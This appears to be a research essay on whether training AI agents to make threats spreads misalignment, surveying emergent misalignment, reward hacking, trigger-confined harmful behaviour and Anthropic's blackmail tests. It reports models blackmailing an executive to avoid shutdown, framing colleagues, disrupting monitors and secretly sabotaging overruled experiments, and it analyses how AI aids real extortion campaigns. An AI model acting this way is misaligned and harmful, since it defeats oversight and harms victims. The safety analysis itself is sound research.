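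OpenAI has also measured whether a model with offensive skills stays within its assignment. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report, describes GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI is giving to selected organizations for authorized security work. The model exceeded its assignment in fewer than 1% of trials, compared with about 5% for its predecessor. The test was modelled on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still worries that a model may recognize a test and change its behaviour, so a low rate isn't proof that the model is safe. OpenAI has published no such rate for GPT-Red, so a developer who cited GPT-Red as evidence that a threat-maker can be trained safely would be relying on the absence of reported problems.

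## Experiments on whether harmful training spreads beyond its task

Researchers have published comparisons of models' ordinary behaviour before and after training them to write insecure code, cheat on tests or answer dangerous requests. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for GPT-Red. Some of the models in these experiments later misbehaved in unrelated situations, while others hardly changed. None of the experiments rewarded threats in a game between agents, so a developer planning such training has to judge which experiment it would most resemble.

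A threat-maker that also lies to its developer or tries to get around its restrictions is harder to contain. If the attacker and defender share weights, as in Self-RedTeam, any side effects of the harmful training end up in the deployed product.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

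Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of models for comparison. One set learned to give secure answers to the same requests and stayed well behaved. The other learned the same insecure answers, but the users in its examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and these models didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant who gives a teacher flawed code needn't be malicious, but one who slips it to an unsuspecting customer probably is. On this view, training a model to give users insecure code they didn't ask for teaches it that it is a malicious assistant.

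If that is right, the effect of the training depends heavily on how the developer presents the game. A threat-maker told that it is helping to protect another agent resembles the assistant who helps the teacher. One that is told only to make money, and learns on its own to do so by making threats, is closer to the assistant who deceives the customer.

Training on material other than insecure code can also produce the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. An affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a developer who tested her threat-maker only with such requests could wrongly conclude that it was unchanged.

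The misbehaviour also varies considerably from one test question to another, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for a version of the model that learned the task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question after harmful training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. A developer might use such predictions to decide which tests to run first, though nobody has tried this for threats.

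### Cheating learned by trial and error

Betley and colleagues' models learned by copying written examples, whereas a threat-maker would learn from reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a closer case. They used reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks, where a model could earn its reward by tricking the tests instead of solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Models that learned to reward hack also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

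Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's models or training tasks, so in March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. A model earned most of its reward if the tests passed, whether or not its program worked. In some runs, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. In others, the model had first been trained on roughly 70,000 invented documents that described them.

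The table gives the share of misaligned responses in several runs that learned to cheat. The runs with prompts are among the most misaligned of their kind.

| Model, and how it learned of the loopholes | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
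| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |

The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but their wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. They rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions, and two runs of the same small model differed by 26 percentage points in how often they framed a colleague. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed in the runs with prompts. When the team accidentally combined the prompts with the documents, one Olmo model framed a colleague 71% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned on average.

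Some of the misbehaviour may not have come from cheating. Golechha and colleagues gave other copies the same training with the loopholes closed, and the smaller Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned. A developer who compared her threat-making agent only with the model she started from could likewise attribute changes to learning to threaten when they came from the rest of the training. She would also need to compare it with a copy trained in the same game without the ability to threaten.

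Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results were weaker than Anthropic's. Their models were fairly small, and three loopholes are easy to memorize, so the models may have learned a few tricks without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. Open models may also have a weaker sense of identity, and a model may need to regard an action as both wrong and its own before it concludes that it is a bad model. None of these explanations is reassuring about a capable threat-maker, because it would probably start as a leading model with a well-developed character and would have to find new threats for each target as memorized ones stopped working.

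One way to limit side effects is to penalize a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tested this in only a few runs. A larger penalty seemed to go with less misalignment, but it also made the models' written reasoning less honest. A model would write as though it were solving the problem and then cheat. If the same thing happened to a threat-maker, the developer would have a milder agent whose plans were harder to tell from its written reasoning.

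### Telling the model that the behaviour is allowed

Developers usually deal with cheating by no longer rewarding it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several ways of doing this, including penalties for attempts that a detector identifies as cheating. The developer of a threat-maker can't stop rewarding threats, because making them is what the agent is trained to do.

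MacDiarmid and colleagues also used a method called inoculation prompting, which the developer could adopt. During training, they told the model that cheating on the coding tasks was allowed, and this substantially reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere. The reasoning is the same as for the teacher who asked for insecure code: training a model to break a rule with permission is less likely to give it the general character of a rule-breaker. The method suits a sparring game well because the developer could truthfully tell the model that threats are permitted and that nobody will be hurt.

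Later results are less favourable. Golechha and colleagues trained a small Olmo model under six instructions about cheating. On the tests of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, the model was most misaligned when the instruction permitted cheating.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies: permission, mixing the harmful examples with ordinary conversations, and training on ordinary conversations afterwards. All three worked on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when the researchers reworded the questions or added an instruction to make them resemble the harmful training.

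| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

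The first reminder was an instruction to fill in a template formatted as computer code, and the last was a note about preparing material for a class. Neither asked for anything harmful. Later training on ordinary conversations removed nearly all of the effect, so it looks like the best of these remedies. But it would be a poor remedy for a threat-making agent if it also weakened the skill the developer wanted to keep.

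Models trained to write insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, had seemed unaffected. This was the most reassuring comparison for a sparring game, where threats also serve a legitimate purpose. However, GPT-4.1 trained this way misbehaved when someone mentioned a legitimate purpose, which undermines the comparison. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the result depends on the model.

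An instruction that permits a behavior during training can later trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt Hitler's identity, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When tested without the instruction, most of these models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it. With the instruction restored, the rate was nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona in many cases, apparently because the models responded to the wording rather than the meaning.

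These experiments mostly trained models on text that other models had written. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and training on a model's own text seems to reduce the spread somewhat. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, it then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the test questions if it had written the training examples itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Under similar or opposite instructions, the version trained on its own examples gave no misaligned answers. But training on its own examples didn't help Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

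A developer should probably still give permission, since it takes almost no effort and often reduces the damage. But good behavior on standard questions doesn't prove that the permission worked. She would have to test the model in situations that resemble sparring, such as a dispute over money with somebody who has just refused an offer, because a deployed negotiating agent will face such situations constantly.

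### Confining a behaviour to a marked role

Some developers may want a single model to play both sides of the game, because it is cheaper and self-play worked well against jailbreaks. They could mark the threat-making role with a distinctive instruction and train the model never to make threats without it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* comes closest to testing whether such a marker would confine threats to that role.

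In the main experiment, Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it each harmful request in two forms, plainly worded and rewritten as a maths problem. They rewarded the model for fully answering the maths version and penalised it for answering the plain one. They then tested it on 313 harmful requests that weren't used in training.

Before training, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the requests phrased as maths problems. After 60 training steps, it did so for 82%. It also became somewhat more willing to answer requests rewritten as programming tasks, but its willingness barely changed for requests that were worded plainly, set in a story or introduced with "Hypothetically".

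The original model had already answered a few of the maths versions, so the training could build on existing behaviour. In a second experiment, the marker was an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the people grading the model. This marker had no effect at first, but after 150 training steps the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with it and under 1% of those without it.

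On these figures, a marker works very well, but the second experiment was a single training run. Partway through, the model answered up to a third of the requests that lacked the marker. The separation between marked and unmarked requests appeared only later, as the penalties took effect. A developer who stopped training once her agent threatened convincingly might therefore stop when it was most likely to make threats without the marker.

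The boundary was also imprecise. A paraphrase that shared none of the marker's key words still produced harmful answers, and even openings that denied the user was a grader had some effect. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, answered general questions normally. But it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of those about making quick money in the maritime industry, though neither topic involved food.

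An agent trained to make threats in a marked role could similarly make them in response to anything that resembles the role. Other people write much of what a deployed agent reads, so someone could include a passage resembling the marker, either by accident or to provoke a threat that would embarrass the agent's owner. Keeping the marker secret would give limited protection if a rough imitation also worked.

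### Side effects outside the marked role

Tests of whether a model answers harmful questions can miss changes in how it acts when it has tools. Khursheed and colleagues also placed their models in simulated companies, where they could leak confidential documents, blackmail someone or let a person die. The original model took a harmful action in 2.4% of samples. Every model they tested took harmful actions more often after the training on maths problems.

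To check whether the reward for harmful answers was responsible, they ran controls with two of their models, replacing the harmful maths problems with harmless requests and keeping the rest of the training the same. These models took harmful actions 6 to 11 percentage points less often than those trained on the harmful problems. The reward had therefore changed how the models acted in situations that weren't phrased as maths problems, even though they still refused harmful requests made in plain words.

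No model blackmailed anyone. In the published example, a model forwards confidential documents to an outsider who claims to share its goals. The training also did not produce the extreme answers that Betley and colleagues saw. On their eight general questions, at most 0.5% of any model's answers were seriously misaligned.

This is evidence of a modest side effect, which is a concern if the threat-maker and its target share a model. Even if a developer found that her agent never threatened anyone outside its marked role, the training could have made it more likely to reveal confidential information. Keeping the threat-maker's weights separate, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, avoids this problem for the target, but the threat-maker could still become less trustworthy towards the people who run it.

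### Whether good character holds

Most of the models in these company simulations had been through character training, which teaches a model to follow a consistent set of principles. Khursheed and colleagues wrote five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two made it easy to check whether the model had learned the rules. They trained the model first on invented documents about its character, then on sample answers that followed the rules, and finally with reinforcement learning, using another model as judge.

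The table shows what happened when they then rewarded these models for harmful answers to maths problems. In one variation, they kept rewarding the model for following its rules on the other requests.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, still rewarded for following its rules | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

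Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model trained without that rule resisted the change about equally well. Reminding the trained models of their rules reduced harmful answers, but most of the effect remained. A developer therefore couldn't rely on putting a threat-maker's principles back in the prompt to restore its good behaviour.

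The models also learned to justify their harmful answers. By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often included no justification.

If a threat-maker trained from a well-behaved model writes out its excuses, a monitor can look for them and give early warning. But an agent that has practised explaining why a rule doesn't cover the present case may find it easier to do so with other rules, including the one that confines it to simulated victims. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test whether the habit transfers to other rules.

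Rewarding cheating in programming produced a similar result. On one set of impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and on a second set of tasks automated monitors caught fewer of their cheats, apparently because these models cheated on problems where cheating was harder to spot. Mixing in conversations that rewarded the model for following its rules didn't reduce the cheating. If the same holds for threats, a developer can't offset training in extortion by rewarding good conduct in a different setting.

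Character training still had some benefit outside the rewarded behaviour. After both had learned to cheat at programming, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original on short writing tasks that invited cheating. After training on maths problems, the original model lied more under pressure, while the character-trained models barely did. This gives some reason to start from a well-behaved model, although all these results come from one fairly small model and a deliberately artificial reward.

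### How a game of threats might differ

A threat-maker's training would differ from all of these experiments in ways that could make side effects smaller or larger. People who bluff within the rules of poker don't usually become liars at home, and a model trained on many texts about such games might likewise treat its threats as moves in a game. It would also learn from its own attempts, which helped GPT-4.1.

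On the other hand, insecure code harms someone only if it is later used, and a cheated test may harm nobody. A threat-maker practises hurting an opponent that responds, and it gets more reward as it improves. If the reward also made it spiteful, the problem would start within the game. Its opponents would also be language models, so it would be practising on opponents very similar to the AI agents it might meet elsewhere.

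A fairly small experiment could show which effect is larger. The developer could train one copy of a model in a bargaining game where it can make threats, train a second copy in the same game without that ability, and leave a third as it is. She would then test all three for honesty, leaking and obedience to restrictions, both in ordinary settings and in settings that resemble the game. She could try this on a small model before building a capable threat-maker. But she would have to repeat the tests on the larger model whatever the small one showed, because side effects in the UK experiments differed from model to model with no consistent effect of size.

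## Evidence on whether the target learns to threaten

A developer can delete the threat-maker or lock it away, but trains the target to release it. If the target has learned to threaten, anyone who deals with it may face extortion. The target could learn this by sharing weights with the threat-maker, by copying the threat-maker's lines, or by discovering that threatening back earns more reward than refusing. Sharing and copying are fairly easy to avoid, but the reward for threatening back is harder to remove.

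### Shared weights

When one model plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam, training rewards the same weights for attacking and for defending. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another method of this kind for jailbreaks, in which both rewards update the shared weights at once and a setting determines how much each counts. The model's instructions specify which role it plays.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker and defender in AdvGame separate weights for this reason, arguing in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. This seems too strong for ordinary use, because Self-RedTeam's defenders did get better at refusing harmful requests. But those results don't show what the same model would do if a user gave it the attacker's instructions.

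Sharing weights also causes a practical problem. Paulus and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so they used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker. A developer who uses one model for both roles might have to weaken refusals in the model she means to deploy, whereas with two models she can limit that change to the threat-maker. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from an internal "helpful-only" model and the defender from a smaller model in the GPT-5 series.

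Separate weights therefore close this route, and they don't seem to make the defender weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who also used separate models, got lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam with the same 7-billion-parameter defender. Their version of the defender also answered more of the harmless requests in XSTest. The methods differ in other ways, so separation may not have caused the improvement, but the result shows that a developer doesn't need to share weights to get a robust defender.

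### Copying the threat-maker's lines

In supervised training, a model learns to predict the next word of example texts. If the examples are whole transcripts of sparring games, the target learns to predict the threat-maker's lines as well as its own, so it learns to write threats. The developer can avoid this by training the target to predict only its own replies, with the rest of the transcript provided as context.

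Reinforcement learning on the target's own outputs makes the target's replies more or less likely, while the threat-maker's messages are only input. The target may still try a threat itself after reading several, because language models tend to pick up the style of a conversation. If the attempt earns a reward, training will reinforce it.

Harmful material in the input isn't necessarily bad for a model if it learns from good replies. Kutasov and colleagues tested placing instructions before well-behaved answers during training. One instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This normally increases misbehaviour, but they report that putting it before very well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour by more. A target that reads thousands of threats and always answers them well might benefit in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

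### Counter-threats that pay

Baumann's example of Bob's button showed that a counterthreat can deter an extorter. The constructed example shows how strongly training could favour counterthreats. Suppose the target can retaliate after the threat-maker carries out a threat, and that retaliating takes 5 points from the threat-maker and 2 from the target.

Carrying out a threat now loses the threat-maker 6 points instead of 1, so threatening stops being profitable once the target refuses more than one time in three, instead of three in four. Over 100 episodes, the threat-maker can carry out 33 threats before the target gives in and still profit, down from 74. Each threat carried out loses the target 12 points instead of 10, so retaliation raises the target's score if it reduces the number of threats carried out by more than a sixth.

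If the threat-maker believes the target's warning of retaliation, it never carries out its threat and the target loses nothing. Penalizing the target only for harm it actually does would not discourage these counter-threats, because a successful one does no harm. Counter-threats are also close to extortion, since a target that can credibly say it will take 5 points if attacked can also demand 3 points for leaving its opponent alone.

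No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models discover counter-threats in repeated play. The jailbreak experiments aren't evidence either way, because their defenders couldn't hurt the attacker.

A developer can close this route during training by copying that design, so that the target can pay or refuse but never retaliate. She could also let the target report every extortion attempt to its owner. If it does so whatever the extorter does next, the report may deter extortion, but it isn't a threat, because the extorter can't prevent it by complying.

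If she wants the target to practise holding back, she has to leave retaliation available and penalize every use or mention of it. The penalty would have to be large. If retaliating once prevents 28 later executions, the target saves 278 points, so a 20-point penalty wouldn't discourage it. The grading program would also have to recognize veiled threats, or the target would learn to make those instead.

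### Blackmail by models that nobody trained to threaten

Some models have made threats very often without any co-training. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in the role of Alex, an AI agent that managed a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut Alex down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

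In the main version, Alex also had the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning. The emails implied that Kyle's colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Nobody told the models to blackmail Kyle. The table shows how often some of the models did so, out of 100 runs each.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
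|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, so having embarrassing information was not enough by itself to make the models resort to blackmail. But a target facing an extorter is in much the same position as Alex. Somebody is about to damage what it is supposed to protect, and it may know something that person wants to keep secret. Co-training therefore prepares the target for a situation in which several ordinary models have made threats.

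In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote Kyle an email that hinted at what it knew and gave him seven minutes to reconsider. The model wrote in its reasoning that the message avoided an explicit threat and preserved deniability. A grading program that looked for explicit threats could easily miss an email like this.

Instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. A developer therefore can't assume that instructing the target not to make counter-threats will stop it from making them.

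The experiment has obvious weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They closed off harmless ways for Alex to pursue its goal, and they put the important facts so close together that the affair may have looked like a clue the model was meant to use. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary work. Anthropic had seen no such case in real use when it published the results.

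The models may also have recognized the test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. This suggests that an unrealistic scenario may make blackmail look rarer than it is. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines its behaviour.

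### How Anthropic reduced the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether the behaviour had carried over from other training, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The model seems to have treated Alex's situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from.

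Several results fit this explanation. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness further improved behaviour, which would be surprising if that training had caused the misbehaviour.

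If stories about good AIs can make a model behave better, then sparring transcripts, which are stories about AIs extorting each other, might make it behave worse. A developer should therefore keep them out of the general training text for later models, and has a reason not to publish them in bulk, because other developers might collect them as training data.

As a first remedy, Kutasov and colleagues wrote scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives average misbehaviour across tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

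| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics in the answers | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | about 1% |

They then matched the best of these results with about 1/28 as much text, using conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and has no chance to blackmail anyone.

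The small improvement from 22% to 15% suggests that a target trained on thousands of examples of polite refusal may still make threats in slightly different situations, so its developer should also train it to explain why threatening people is wrong. Training on scenarios that resemble the tests can also make the test results misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lowered misbehaviour on the tests but not in a broader audit.

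The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like those tests, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. The zero for Opus 4.5 is more convincing because Anthropic didn't train it on such scenarios. However, the original scenarios have been public since 2025, so the training data for newer models may include descriptions of them.

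Despite the low blackmail rate, models also still sometimes resist decisions they object to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put each of 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where the project lead had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but nearly always told the team.

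Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. They still show that a developer should test for more than threats, because a target that has learned never to threaten an opponent might still sabotage it secretly.

### Skill at extracting and skill at resisting

If resisting extortion and committing it depend on the same skill, training a target to resist could make it a better extorter even if nobody rewarded it for extortion. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) compared how well eight language models could get money from another model and how well they could keep their own. In each game, one model played a friendly fundraiser or salesperson, and the other played someone who had just won $100 and wanted to keep most of it. They talked for up to ten turns, while a third model recorded how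 much money changed hands. Every model played both roles against every other, for 280 games in total.

Each model received one rating for extracting money and another for keeping it. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at extracting money and fifth at keeping it, and GPT-5.2's ranks were the reverse. GPT-5.2 gave up 4.1% of its money on average, compared with 37.1% for Mixtral, the weakest defender.

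Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two skills are independent, but eight models are too few to establish this. By a standard approximation, their rank correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. The correlation between the ratings themselves was 0.63. The extraction ratings were also close together, so luck in a few games could have changed the order.

More data wouldn't answer the developer's question either, because the study compares different models and she needs to know how training changes a single model. Two skills could be unrelated across models and still improve together when one model is trained. They could also be closely related across models because newer models are better at everything, even if training one skill doesn't improve the other. However, one very good defender in AREG was only average at extraction, so the best resistance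 doesn't seem to require the best extraction.

The game also had no threats in it. The fundraiser's instructions ruled out threats, pressure and deception, although the models invented sad stories anyway. About 94% of the successful games involved a donation. A player who said no kept the money and suffered no harm. Sakhawat and Sadab warn that the results may not apply to blackmail.

### Knowing how a threat works

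Keeping the target as ignorant of threats as possible would leave it unable to refuse them reliably. It has to recognize a threat even when the wording isn't threatening, judge whether the other side would carry it out, and distinguish it from a hard bargain. A target that can do all this could probably also write a competent threat.

AREG gives this objection some support. Players who asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money, while those who refused outright did slightly worse. The refusals may not have caused the losses, since players may have refused more often when the fundraiser was pressing hard. Still, asking the right question requires some understanding of the other side's aims, and a target that can tell an empty threat from a real one has an advantage over one that can only refuse.

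However, a model can know how to make a threat without being disposed to make one. In Anthropic's experiments, training changed whether a model would blackmail someone, though it still knew how. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model notices that using Kyle's affair could count as blackmail, calls it "an ethical gray area" and goes ahead. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same scenario lists blackmail as its first option, explains how it would work, rejects it as manipulative and accepts the shutdown.

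Recognizing that blackmail is wrong isn't enough to stop a model from doing it either. Several models in the 2025 tests acknowledged that their plan was unethical and carried it out anyway. Asking a target to explain what is wrong with extortion would therefore tell a developer very little about whether it would extort someone.

A target can learn to understand extortion without practising it. Nobody had trained the agents that Smith and colleagues tested as extorters for this purpose, but when they rejected a proposal after a threat, they usually named the coercion. If a target needs to know more, the developer could have it advise imaginary victims, or sort messages into threats, warnings and ordinary offers. These tasks would reward it for understanding threats without ever rewarding it for making them.

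The knowledge still matters if somebody later changes the target's disposition. Someone who stole its weights could retrain it, and a user might persuade it with a clever prompt that a threat was justified. This is the sound part of Paulus and colleagues' argument about shared weights. But capable models have already learned a good deal about blackmail from ordinary text, so teaching the target to recognize threats probably adds little to what such a person could do. Rewarding it for successful extortion would add more, because it would practise finding what works on a particular victim.

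A developer can measure the target's tendency to threaten by giving it leverage over an opponent that has just threatened it, without telling it to use that leverage. She would count both veiled and explicit threats, and run the same scenarios on the model before co-training for comparison.

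## Reports of AI-assisted extortion and of agents leaving their test environments

Criminals already use ordinary AI models for extortion, and the reported cases give some idea of how much more harm they could do with a leaked threat-making agent. Researchers call this added harm uplift. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. For a leaked threat-making agent, the relevant baseline is what a criminal can already do with a good general model.

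### Extortion with ordinary models

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The report puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but says elsewhere that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

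The criminal gave Claude standing instructions that included a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude helped break into networks and decide which data to take. It then used the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with details about each victim, deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties for delay. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organization with selling the data to other criminals or extorting the individuals whose records had been stolen.

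Unlike the threat-makers discussed so far, a data thief whose victim refuses can still profit by selling the data. If the threat-maker in the constructed example gained 1 point by carrying out a threat, instead of losing 1, threatening would be profitable however often targets refused. A target trained only against threat-makers that lose by carrying out threats might therefore wrongly expect refusal to deter attackers such as data thieves.

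Later cases involved larger sums. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, using Claude to attack companies and, through them, their customers. They posted one technology provider's material on a public website to pressure it to pay. Another criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million from the victim or other buyers for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data.

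AI agents did much of the work in these attacks, but people were still heavily involved in choosing victims and making money from the results. The criminals may not trust a model with those decisions, or they may want to keep control of the proceeds. An agent trained to make threats would specialize in work that these criminals haven't fully handed over to AI.

These reports are better evidence of what is possible than of how often it happens. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical misuse. It sees much less of what people do with other companies' models than with its own, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. In its 2025 account, Anthropic doesn't say whether any victim paid. Its investigators judged that one person with AI can match a whole criminal team, but they had no similar campaign without AI for comparison. Theft and extortion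 of this kind existed before AI, so some of these victims might have been attacked anyway.

### Lower costs and higher payments

Anthropic argues that autonomous AI makes attacks cheaper but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. A threat-maker could increase the payoff by persuading more victims to pay or by persuading them to pay larger sums.

In an invented example, an attack costs $20,000 in labour, the demand is $100,000 and one victim in ten pays, so the criminal loses an average of $10,000 per victim. If a general model cuts the cost to $2,000, he makes $8,000 instead. If a threat-maker then raises the share of victims who pay to 15%, he makes $13,000. The general model, which criminals already have, accounts for $18,000 of the $23,000 gain.

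The threat-maker's skill matters more when the targets are small. If the demand is $10,000 and the attack still costs $2,000, the criminal breaks even when one victim in five pays. Raising the payment rate from 15% to 25% turns an average loss of $500 per victim into a profit of $500. A modest improvement in persuasion could therefore make it profitable to extort many people and small businesses that criminals now leave alone.

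### Which steps training would improve

The uplift would probably differ between the steps of extortion. The last column of the table is a judgement, because no one has published tests of a trained threat-maker.

| Step | What ordinary models have done | What training might add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leverage | Helped break into networks and sorted stolen data | Little, if the training game supplies the leverage |
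| Choosing the demand | Estimated a suitable ransom from a victim's finances | Practice at finding the most that a target will pay |
| Wording it | Written detailed notes for each victim | Some improvement on an already strong skill |
| Negotiating | Suggested points to raise | Probably the most, through practice with targets that resist |
| Executing | Prepared plans for releasing or selling data | Little skill, but perhaps more credible threats |

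In the co-training game described earlier, the developer gives the threat-maker its leverage, so it gets no practice at breaking into computers or finding secrets. Ordinary models have already helped criminals a great deal with both. If the developer rewarded the threat-maker for finding its own leverage, the target would face more realistic threats, but a leak of the threat-maker would be much more dangerous.

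Choosing a demand and negotiating over it are harder to learn from general text, because the best choice depends on how a particular victim responds. In training, a threat-making agent would get thousands of attempts at both, with immediate feedback. But that feedback would come from AI models, while the victims in the reported cases were organizations run by people. The agent might learn which phrases make a language model give in, yet gain little skill at pressuring a hospital director.

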